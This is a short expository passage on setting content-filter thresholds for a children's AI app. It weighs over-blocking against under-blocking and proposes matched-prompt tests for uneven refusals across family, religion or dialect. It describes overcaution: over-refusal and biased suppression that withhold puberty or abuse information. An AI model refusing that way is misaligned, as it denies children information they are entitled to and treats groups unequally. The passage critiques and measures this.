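If showing a child an inappropriate text is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the operator should block any text that is more than 50% likely to be inappropriate. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

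Wrongly blocking a sentence in a bedtime story does little harm, since the model can write another that serves just as well. Blocking does more harm when a child needs a particular answer. A strict filter on sexual content might withhold an explanation of puberty or leave a child unable to ask about abuse. The same service may therefore need a strict threshold for stories and a separate, carefully reviewed route for health and safety questions.

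High overall caution does not justify suppressing text associated with some groups more than others. A children's app can ban swearing and still tell a story about a girl with two mothers. The operator can check for uneven suppression by comparing how often the app refuses or changes the subject on matched prompts that differ only in the family, religion or dialect they mention. The test would need about 370 prompts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 2% and 6% at the 5% significance level. XSTest has fewer harmless prompts than that in total.
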